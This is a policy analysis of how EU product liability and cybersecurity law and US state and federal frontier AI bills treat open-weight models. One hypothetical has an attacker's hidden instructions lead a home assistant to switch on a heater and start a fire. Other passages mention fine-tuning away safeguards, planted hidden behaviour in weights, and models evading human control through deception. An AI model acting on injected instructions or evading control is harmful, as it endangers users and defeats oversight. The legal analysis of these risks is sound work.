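*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable without fault, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Only natural persons can claim compensation, which covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of personal data files.

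The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that integrates such software into its own product is still liable for damage caused by a defect in it, even though the software's developer is not.

If an AI product's technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its causal link to the damage, the court must presume the defect or the link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. A contract cannot limit liability towards the injured person, so the "as is" clause in most open-source licences does not protect against such a claim.

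Member states had until 9 December 2026 to transpose the Directive into national law. Until a state does so, the Directive creates no duties between private parties, so an injured person has to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as possible. The defences available to manufacturers can also differ between states that have transposed it. Under the Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, but states can keep existing laws that deny this defence, and can introduce new ones for specific categories of product.

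### Whether weights are software

Weights alone are probably not software under the wording of the Cyber Resilience Act, which defines software as the part of an electronic information system "which consists of computer code". In its March draft, the Commission takes this to mean either machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code, which someone writes in a programming language. A file of weights contains neither, only numbers that a separate program reads. The law firm BCLP, in *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, reads the definition more broadly, to cover all code that enables orders to be given to a computer, but weights would still have to count as code. The Act's recitals also mention "software and data" as separate things.

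But there is a reasonable argument that weights should count as software under the Act. They determine what an AI system does, much as a program does, and tampering with them can plant hidden behaviour, which is the kind of risk the Act aims to reduce. Many releases also include code for running the model, which is software under any interpretation. The Commission has left the Act's relationship with the AI Act to possible later guidance.

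Classing weights as software would not necessarily benefit their developer, which would also have to show that it had published the source code to use the open-source rules. Weights could count as source code, because the Commission requires public source code so that people can modify a program, and people can modify weights directly by fine-tuning them. But most developers keep their training data and training code private, so a regulator could compare the weights to a compiled program whose source is secret. A company that publishes weights as part of its business would then fall outside the open-source exemption and owe all the manufacturer's duties.

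The Directive does not define software. Under Recital 13, as reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, software is a product whether people install it or use it through the cloud, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Information, such as e-books, media files and "the mere source code of software", is not a product. Source code that a company licenses to a customer is a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, but the Commission notes in its draft that it is not one under the Directive.

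Weights do not fit either of the Directive's categories well. Like an e-book, they are a passive file, but they operate a machine rather than inform a reader. The Directive does treat one kind of data file as a product, digital templates that control machinery such as 3D printers. A claimant could argue that weights are similar, and a developer could reply that legislators had to name those templates because data files are not normally products. Courts will probably find it easier to treat a model as a product once it is part of a working system.

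The Directive defines a component as any item, "whether tangible or intangible", integrated into a product, so weights might be a component without being software. In that case the exclusion for free and open-source software would not literally cover them. The developer could still escape liability if it never placed the weights on the market commercially, but it would have to prove this.

### One release under both laws

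Suppose in January 2028 a laboratory in the EU publishes a model's weights under the MIT licence, with the code to run them and full documentation. The download is free, and the laboratory sells optional support. A manufacturer builds the model into a home assistant that reads messages aloud and controls appliances. An attacker sends a message with hidden instructions. The assistant follows them and switches on a heater, which starts a fire that injures a tenant and destroys her furniture.

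Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the laboratory is not a manufacturer because its support is optional. If it maintains the model, it is probably a steward and needs a cybersecurity policy. The device maker has a manufacturer's full duties. Before selling the assistant, it should have examined the model, for example by checking its update history and public vulnerability databases or by running its own tests. Once it knows of the attack, it has 24 hours to send an early warning. It also has to fix the flaw and tell whoever maintains the model. If the assistant had switched on the heater because it misunderstood the tenant, with no attacker involved, the fault might not be a security vulnerability and these duties might not apply.

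Under the Directive, the tenant can claim from the device maker for her injury and furniture, but not for the assistant itself. The device maker cannot reduce its liability by blaming the attacker. If the maker broke safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, which may include the Cyber Resilience Act, the court must presume that the assistant was defective. The defence that nobody could have discovered the defect would be weak, because researchers have known for years that language models can follow instructions hidden in the text they process.

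The tenant might also sue the laboratory as the maker of a defective component. The laboratory would reply that it supplied free software outside a commercial activity, but the two laws may treat this defense differently. The Commission's guidance, which does not count optional support against the supplier, applies only to the Cyber Resilience Act. Under the Directive, a company can supply a product commercially even if it charges nothing, and a court could decide that giving away a model to attract support customers is commercial supply. The laboratory has a good counterargument, since the EU adopted both laws on the same day and the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act describe them as complementary, but the outcome is uncertain.

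If the laboratory wins, the device maker bears the full cost unless a contract, such as a support agreement, gives it a claim against the laboratory. If the laboratory loses, the two are jointly liable, and the device maker can seek a contribution from the laboratory under national law unless the laboratory was a small enterprise when it released the model and the device maker waived that right by contract.

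Under both laws, a company that substantially modifies a model and then supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer. Whether a modification is substantial depends on its effect on the product's purpose and risk, whereas the AI Act's test uses computing power. Both laws could therefore cover a company that fine-tunes away a model's safeguards with little computing power. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, assigns product liability to those who deploy modified models, but accepts that liability does not cover non-commercial misuse.

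If the laboratory were in Beijing and its release counted as commercial, the tenant could also claim from the importer or the laboratory's authorised representative in the EU. But the laboratory may have no representative if the AI Act's open-source exemption applies, and the importer might be the device maker, which is already liable.

### How the commercial tests differ

The table is based on the assumption that weights count as software and as public source code. If they do not, the open-source rules may not apply.

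| Release by a company or non-profit | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Free, with optional support on sale | no manufacturer's duties, perhaps a steward | unclear |
| Free version alongside a near-identical paid one | manufacturer of the paid version, perhaps steward of the free one | paid version covered, free version unclear |
| Free, but users must provide personal data for advertising | manufacturer | probably covered |
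| Free, from a non-profit that earns money from it for its mission | no manufacturer's duties, perhaps a steward | unclear |
| Free, but the largest companies need a separate licence | not open source, so probably a manufacturer | not open source, so probably covered |

The personal-data result under the Directive is only probable, because such an exchange counts as commercial "in certain instances", according to IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024). Under the clause in the last row, a large developer could lose the open-source exemption in both laws, as it does under the AI Act.

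A release can also count as non-commercial under the Cyber Resilience Act but lose the AI Act's open-source exemption because it is monetised. Under the March draft, an individual who requires users to buy support with the software is not acting commercially if the price only covers costs, including reasonable living expenses. Under the AI Act, requiring users to buy support always removes the exemption.

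### What this means for companies that build on open models

The device maker is a sensible party to hold liable because it chooses the model, profits from the device, and can buy insurance and send out updates, while the laboratory may not know the device exists. But the checks the Cyber Resilience Act suggests work better for ordinary software than for model weights. An engineer can read source code and look for known flaws, but cannot inspect billions of weights for hidden behaviour and has to rely on testing.

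Liability also gives device makers a reason to prefer paid models. The supplier of a commercial hosted model can be liable for a defect alongside the device maker, and a contract can divide the cost between them. If the model is free and its developer is exempt, the device maker pays the full cost, which is hardest on small manufacturers with little insurance. The Cyber Resilience Act allows the Commission to set up voluntary security attestations for free software. If these covered weights, they could reduce the cost of checking an open model, but they would not change who pays after an accident.

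## Open models in the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

American state laws on the most powerful AI models, often called frontier models, apply to the largest developers and have no exemption for those that publish their weights. EU law, by contrast, gives open-source developers some relief from its rules on AI, cybersecurity and product liability. The main dispute in the states has been how much responsibility developers should bear for what others do with a published model. California's SB 1047 would have given developers much of that responsibility, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted narrower laws, and a bill in Congress could override all three.

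### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to "covered models", those whose training both took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the cost threshold would have changed only with inflation.

Before training began, the developer needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and misuse, and the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". That meant stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them. Publishing the weights would not have breached this duty, because copies on other people's computers are outside the developer's control.

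Cloud companies also had to identify any customer that used enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut down the machines on which that customer trained or ran models. An ordinary business running a downloaded model would have used far less computing power.

The duty to prevent critical harm was much harder to meet for open models. Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also included crimes on that scale by a model acting with little human oversight, and harms of similar severity. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable such harm and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If the risk was still unreasonable, the developer could not release the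 model.

These duties also covered copies outside the developer's control. The developer's tests had to consider later modifications, including the removal of safeguards, so the developer could not rely on refusals that fine-tuning could easily remove.

The bill included a version of the marginal-risk test. It did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than covered models and their derivatives. A developer therefore could not defend a release by pointing to an equally large model already available for download. This partly addresses the problem of small increases in risk adding up over many releases.

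The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model with a computing cost of $200 million, the maximum penalties would be $20 million and $60 million. Contract terms that shifted this liability to users in exchange for access were void, so an open-weight licence could not have passed it on to people who downloaded the model.

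### Who answered for a fine-tuned copy

SB 1047 would have made a fine-tuner a developer in its own right if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million. Suppose a laboratory spends $200 million on 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model, or $1 per 10^18 FLOP, and publishes the weights. Three outside parties then fine-tune the model.

| Fine-tuner | Computation | Cost | Status of the new version | Who answers for it |
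|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a hobbyist who removes the safeguards | 10^21 FLOP | $1,000 | unclear | the laboratory, for releasing the original |
| B, a company | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | $20 million | derivative | the laboratory |
| C, a larger company | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | $50 million | new covered model | C |

C exceeds both thresholds, so it needs its own safety protocol, tests and audits. C is the developer of the new model, though the laboratory could still face questions about its original release. C would not become a provider under the EU's rule, because the threshold there would be a third of the original computation, or about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

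B spends more than $10 million but stays below the compute threshold, so its version is a derivative. The laboratory must take reasonable care that this version does not cause critical harm, even if the laboratory has never heard of B.

The definition of a derivative includes unmodified copies, copies changed without fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. It includes fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which A's did not. This is probably a drafting mistake, since it covers an untouched copy but exempts one whose safeguards were removed by fine-tuning below that threshold. The mistake might not have helped the laboratory much, because its tests before release had to address fine-tuning, and a court could find that the original model materially enabled whatever A's version did.

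The bill placed no duties on A, although criminal law would still apply to any attack. A malicious user is far more likely to spend $1,000 than $50 million, so in the most likely cases of misuse only the laboratory would have had duties under SB 1047. The bill's supporters could reasonably say that nobody else could have prevented the harm, because the laboratory decided whether to publish.

### The open-source objections and the amendments

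Critics of the bill included Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. They argued that developers cannot foresee or control what others do with published weights, and that companies facing liability for it would keep their models closed, so universities and start-ups would lose the models they build on. Li also objected to the shutdown requirement, arguing that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer might have to switch off.

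These objections were strongest against the early drafts. One draft required the developer to determine, before training, whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. An open-weight developer could hardly give that assurance, since people keep finding new ways to improve a model after its release.

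Legislators dealt with some of these points. They had already limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, which answered most of Li's objection, and in August 2024 they made further changes:

- Fine-tuners who spent less than $10 million would not count as developers.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety.
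- False statements to the state no longer carried criminal penalties for perjury.
- The attorney general could seek civil penalties over a developer's safety duties only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

The $10 million threshold protected small companies that build on open models, but not the original developer, which still had to consider what others might do with the weights. The size of that burden would have depended on the courts, which could have compared a developer's safety protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models when judging reasonable care. Most of those developers host their models and can monitor users, so an open-weight developer that tested just as carefully might still have compared poorly.

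### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, more because of its scope than because of open source. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models could be equally dangerous. He also wrote that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

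Newsom's point about size has held up well for open models. SB 1047 would not have covered Kimi K2.5, whose training took about a seventeenth of California's compute threshold. After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, including Li, to advise on the next attempt. But the law he signed a year later kept the 10^26 threshold instead of basing coverage on capabilities or uses.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

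SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. A later California Assembly committee paper quotes a warning that measures based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. Disclosure is a way to gather that evidence without first deciding which models are too dangerous to release.

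California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must notify an authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. It has no shutdown duty, no requirement for outside audits and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

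Publishing weights counts as deployment, because the law's definition includes making a model available to others for modification or copying. A large developer that plans an open release must therefore:

- apply its framework to the model and decide whether to release it;
- publish the transparency report, including a summary of its risk assessment, no later than the weights;
- protect the weights against theft until it releases them;
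- report any critical safety incident it later discovers.

A company that already tests its models can meet these requirements without difficulty. As in the EU, the duty to report incidents is weaker once the weights are public.

SB 53 prohibits a company from publishing a dangerous model only if the release would violate the company's own framework. A developer that promises to withhold weights above a certain level of risk therefore takes on more legal exposure than one that makes no such promise.

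The law also makes developers less responsible for derivatives. A frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model, so a hobbyist who fine-tunes a large open model does not become one. The original developer has no general duty to prevent harm from the hobbyist's version. In the earlier example, SB 53 would not make anyone responsible for A's model itself, although the laboratory, if its revenue was above $500 million, would have to assess catastrophic risk before releasing the original.

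### New York and Illinois

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing, which could have included some efficient models that fall below a simple compute threshold. The bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, so a small laboratory that distilled someone else's model would have been exempt.

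Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments removed the release ban and the distillation clause and replaced most of the bill's content with rules modelled on SB 53. The amended Act keeps New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, which must register with the office. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

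| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releases with unreasonable risk | yes | no | yes | no |
| Shutdown duty | yes, for copies the developer controls | no | no | no |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audits | yearly | no | no | no |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

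For a company that publishes weights, the amendments are the most important part of New York's law. A court could have ruled a release unlawful under the version the legislature passed because users could remove the safeguards. Under the amended version, the company must mainly show that it published its plans, followed them and reported incidents.

Illinois went further than California and New York on verification. Its legislature passed SB 315 before the first draft of the federal bill appeared in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and the law brings back the outside audits that SB 1047 had proposed. Audits address a weakness of disclosure laws, under which companies report on themselves. Their value for open models depends on timing. If an auditor discovers a skipped test six months after launch, the operator of a hosted model can still fix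 the problem, but copies of an open model will already have spread.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, days after President Trump ordered voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that they split up the 269-page draft because as many as eight House committees would otherwise have had to consider it. The rules for the largest models became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July.

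The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same compute threshold as California and has three levels of duties:

- Every developer above 10^26 FLOP must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- Developers that have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo a yearly audit.
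- Those that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion must also hire a federally licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months on whether their safeguards are adequate.

The spending test matters for open-weight developers because a developer that gives its models away may spend far more than it earns. A developer with $200 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending over three years would have to publish a framework under the federal bill but not under SB 53.

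The bill has no exemption for open models, and it lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification. A company that has hosted a model for a year and then publishes its weights would need a new transparency report, including its assessment of catastrophic risk. This is a sensible rule, since the risks change when the company gives up control. But the report can come out at the same time as the weights, so outsiders might have no chance to object. A verification organisation would also monitor the largest developers, and the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment, but the release would not need approval from either.

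As in SB 53, information does not count towards catastrophic risk if a similar version is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. This is stricter than SB 1047, which would have let a developer cite smaller models already in circulation as the public source.

The bill is less clear than SB 53 about whether fine-tuners count as frontier developers. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model with the required amount of computation, and it counts the original training run towards a modified model's total. The more natural reading is that a fine-tuner must have used that much computation itself. But the bill could also be read to make anyone who fine-tunes an open model above 10^26 FLOP a frontier developer, who would owe a transparency report, with penalties of up to $1 million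 a day. Congress could settle the question by adopting California's wording.

The Commerce Department could raise the bill's compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. It could therefore exempt weaker models as computing gets cheaper, but only Congress could extend the law to efficient models that fall below the threshold, such as Kimi K2.5.

### Emergency orders and shutdown powers

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on fresh findings. Unless the order provides otherwise, it would also apply to fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the model, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Violations would carry civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful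 violations could lead to ten years in prison.

The order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts in concert with them, so it is not a full power to recall an open model. The developer would have to stop distributing the weights and could not get around the order by releasing a fine-tuned version. A hosting platform that kept the developer's download page open after learning of the order would probably also be in violation. Someone who had already downloaded the model and was working independently would not be bound, and could go on modifying and sharing it. The order is therefore much more useful in the first hours or days of a release than later.

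A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would bring back the shutdown duty. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year from offering them to others. A developer that publishes weights for free and earns little from hosting would fall outside the bill. The bill might still cover a cloud company that makes $500 million from running the same open model for customers, and that company is the one that could switch the model off.

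### Preemption and the state of play in December 2026

Industry groups have wanted Congress to preempt, or override, state AI rules, and there is a particular argument for doing so with open models. A company can withdraw a hosted service from one state, but a developer cannot publish weights in only 49 states. A single strict state could therefore influence releases everywhere, which is a problem if its rule is bad and an advantage if Congress fails to act.

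In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, disputes that the president can override state AI laws. The June 2026 draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years.

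The FRONTIER Act as introduced is narrower in subject but has no time limit. States could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still enforce general laws, regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of the preemption clause.

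Read literally, the clause would leave room for the most contested parts of SB 1047, the ban on releasing dangerous models and the shutdown requirement. Neither is a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting rule, so a state could argue that it was still free to adopt them. The sponsors may not have intended this, and a developer would certainly challenge such a law. But as worded, the clause would displace state rules that open-weight developers can easily follow, and it would not clearly block the release bans and shutdown requirements they fear.

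The introduced text also creates a gap, because preemption would start on enactment while large developers would have at least a year before they needed a federal framework or audit. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise welcomed the bill, asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements were ready, which seems an easy change to make.

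Trahan has since moved away from the original clause. On 19 November she published an outline under which the federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. The full text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Congress adopted this version, Illinois could probably keep any audit rules stricter than the federal ones, and California could pass a stricter rule for open releases. The federal law would then set a national minimum for developers rather than the single rulebook that industry wants.

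The two sponsors may no longer agree. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan might advance the new version without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which strengthens her position from January. The introduced bill was still in committee in early December. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

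## US federal policy: monitoring open models without restricting them

Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, so federal policy on open-weight models comes mainly from the White House, through executive orders that a later president can revoke. In 2023 President Biden ordered a study of open-weight models, and the agency responsible advised the government to monitor them without restricting them. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration has since promoted open models. In August 2026 it reportedly left them out of its voluntary review of powerful new models.

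### The 2023 executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its main category was the "dual-use foundation model". Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, a model belonged to this category if it:

- learned from broad data, generally without human labels;
- had at least tens of billions of parameters;
- worked across a wide range of contexts;
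- performed very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception.

A model still met the definition if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses. This was sensible because users of open-weight models can remove the safeguards. The minimum size was less sensible, since Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was too small to meet the definition but beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

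The order told the Commerce Department to use its Defense Production Act powers to make companies report on their dual-use models. Companies had to disclose their training plans, who owned and held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 FLOP in just under twelve days.

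The reporting duty did not stop anyone from publishing weights, but it would have let the government learn of a large training run and its test results while the developer still held the only copy. However, few open models would have triggered it. Even DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 would have been exempt if American companies had developed them.

The order also asked for a study of models with widely available weights. Commerce had 270 days to report to the president, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The department gave the work to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), its agency for telecommunications and internet policy. NTIA received 332 public comments, held two public events, and published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* on 30 July 2024.

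### How NTIA applied marginal risk

NTIA based its analysis on marginal risks and benefits. In NTIA's *Background*, the chapter on method, a risk counts as marginal only if:

- it is greater with widely available weights than with closed ones;
- it is greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technology, such as search engines;
- it comes from future releases and exceeds the risk from models people can already download.

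If a company releases a model that writes convincing phishing emails, but several downloadable models already write them equally well, the release adds no marginal risk because it fails the last condition. If the model could break into computers better than any open model or free hacking tool, its release would probably meet all three conditions. A closed model with the same skill would be less dangerous, because its operator could block attackers' accounts.

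The last condition would let many small increases in risk add up. NTIA recognized part of this problem when it warned that the existence of unsafe open models did not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one.

### What the evidence showed in 2024

NTIA found little evidence that open weights had increased the most serious risks. It concluded in *Public Safety* that no existing model, open or closed, helped with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more than information already on the internet. It added that information may not be the main obstacle, since making a pathogen or toxin also takes equipment and laboratory skill.

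The evidence on cyberattacks was less clear. Attackers could already download free hacking tools such as Metasploit and might not bother to adapt a language model. NTIA thought open models would help attackers most with phishing and other deception in the near term. It also saw benefits for defenders, who could fine-tune an open model on sensitive security data without sending the data to another company.

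Some of the evidence pointed to future danger. Researchers had removed the safeguards from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200 without reducing its performance. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that less than a month after the release of Evo, a model trained on DNA, someone had fine-tuned it on data about a class of viruses that infect humans. A developer that keeps dangerous material out of its training data therefore cannot be sure that no one will later train the model on it.

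NTIA's *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* said that models were changing too fast to conclude whether open weights brought more marginal risk than benefit. NTIA also lacked a good comparison between modified open models and closed models that users had tricked into misbehaving. The timing of research added to the uncertainty, because most researchers study models that are already public, and proof that a model is too dangerous to publish may arrive only after its publication.

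These findings describe models from mid-2024. NTIA's evidence on cyber risk is out of date because GLM-5.3 has since produced working attacks on Firefox, but NTIA's point about timing still applies.

### The three approaches

NTIA compared three policies in NTIA's *Policy Approaches*: restricting weights, monitoring models while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness.

Restrictions could range from an outright ban on publication to export controls, government approval before release, or a compulsory staged release. Their main advantage is keeping dangerous models away from criminals and rival states. But they also slow safety research, which often depends on access to weights, and could push investment abroad. They do little if other countries let their developers publish equally capable models. They could also miss existing harms, because people make sexual images of children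 and non-consenting adults with image models far too small to meet the order's definition. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights as speech, an issue the courts would have to settle.

Monitoring would give the government time to hire experts, develop tests and aim any later restriction at a specific danger. It would cost public money, and reporting duties would be hardest on small companies. NTIA also acknowledged that a badly run programme could cost a lot without reducing the risks much.

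Under the last approach, the government could leave developers alone or support open models through subsidies and public purchasing. This would impose the fewest burdens and could help small businesses and universities, which cannot afford to train large models. NTIA objected mainly that the government would learn less about emerging risks and be less able to respond to them.

NTIA recommended monitoring open models. The summary in its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advises against restricting model weights "at this time" but leaves open the option of restricting certain classes of model. This was a reasonable position given the evidence, but it depended on the government's ability to notice danger early. NTIA said the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

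### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting

NTIA's *Recommendations* proposed a repeating cycle in which the government would first collect evidence through audits, its own tests and outside research. NTIA wanted the government to look especially closely at closed models that were ahead of the best open ones, since their abilities would probably appear in open models later. NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their developers published the weights, and it wanted the results made public where possible.

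For each risk, agencies would keep a list of warning signs, a threshold for each sign and possible responses. The signs could be technical, such as a model's ability to act on its surroundings, or social, such as how many people use it. Agencies would use compute and parameter counts only as a rough first filter.

Agencies would then compare the evidence with the thresholds. An important measure was the "policymaking runway", the time between a new ability appearing in a leading closed model and appearing in an open one. Governments can use that time to test defences, warn companies or restrict a release.

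If a risk crossed its threshold, the government could ban distribution of a class of models, allow only hosted versions or require hosting platforms to remove the weights. NTIA thought such measures might be possible under existing export-control law or might need an act of Congress, but it did not examine the question in detail. It noted that restrictions would face fewer constitutional challenges if they targeted something a model does, such as evading human control, than if they targeted expression. The government could also leave the weights unrestricted and reduce the risk in other ways, such as restricting dangerous materials or improving phishing filters.

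### What would have triggered restrictions

NTIA's general test was whether marginal risks substantially outweighed marginal benefits, and the agency wanted significant evidence before any restriction on access to weights. It set no threshold at which the government would have to restrict a model. NTIA's *Appendix* shows how a more exact test might work, using the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon. The example combines how much training the person needs with how hard the materials are to get.

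| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | models or materials | materials |
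| Specialist supplier, light regulation | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | models or materials | no action |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | models | models | no action | no action |

"Models" means restricting both open weights and access to closed models of a given class. "Materials" means restricting the physical ingredients, and "fine-tuning" means applying security controls to customers who fine-tune closed models through an API.

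Restricting models is an option in 11 of the 16 cases in NTIA's table, but the only option in two. In those two cases, the materials are already heavily regulated, yet someone with a bachelor's degree or less could still build the weapon with the model's help. In the other 14, an agency could choose a measure that does not affect open developers. NTIA described the table as an illustration, and specialists would have set the actual thresholds.

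The table also partly avoids the problem of small increases adding up, because it is based on what a person can do with a model's help, however little the latest release added. A series of small improvements would eventually move the risk from the doctorate column to the bachelor's column, which would change the list of responses. An agency could lose this advantage if it counted only what the newest model added, as NTIA's definition of marginal risk suggests.

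It is unclear whether any agency built the full monitoring system NTIA recommended. The recommendations had no legal force, and the executive order behind them was revoked less than six months after the report appeared. Parts of the system exist. CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, has evaluated open models after their release, and Epoch AI tracks how far they lag behind closed ones. But there is no known threshold at which the government would respond to an open model.

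### The 2025 revocation and the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Another order that month (Federal Register, 2025) directed officials to review all agency actions under Biden's order and write an action plan for AI. The revocation ended the reporting duty and the White House's instructions to prepare for dangerous models, but it lifted no restriction on open weights because Biden's order had not imposed one. Voluntary arrangements continued, including agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major new models before and after release.

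*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, argues that open models free start-ups from dependence on one supplier and let businesses and governments use AI on data too sensitive to send to an outside company. It also argues that American open models would have strategic value if they became a global standard. The plan leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer and recommends that the government create a supportive environment for open models.

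The plan also recommends giving start-ups and academics better access to computing power, partly through a shared national research facility. It gives NTIA, which had proposed the monitoring system a year earlier, the job of bringing companies and other interested groups together to promote open models among small and medium-sized businesses. Under another part of the plan, CAISI would evaluate advanced models for national security risks, but the section on open models contains no threshold or process for deciding that a model is too dangerous to publish.

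Of NTIA's three approaches, the Action Plan comes closest to promoting openness. It also changed the main reason for supporting open models. NTIA had emphasised research, competition and privacy, with geopolitics as one consideration among several. The Action Plan gave more weight to whether other countries would build on American or Chinese models.

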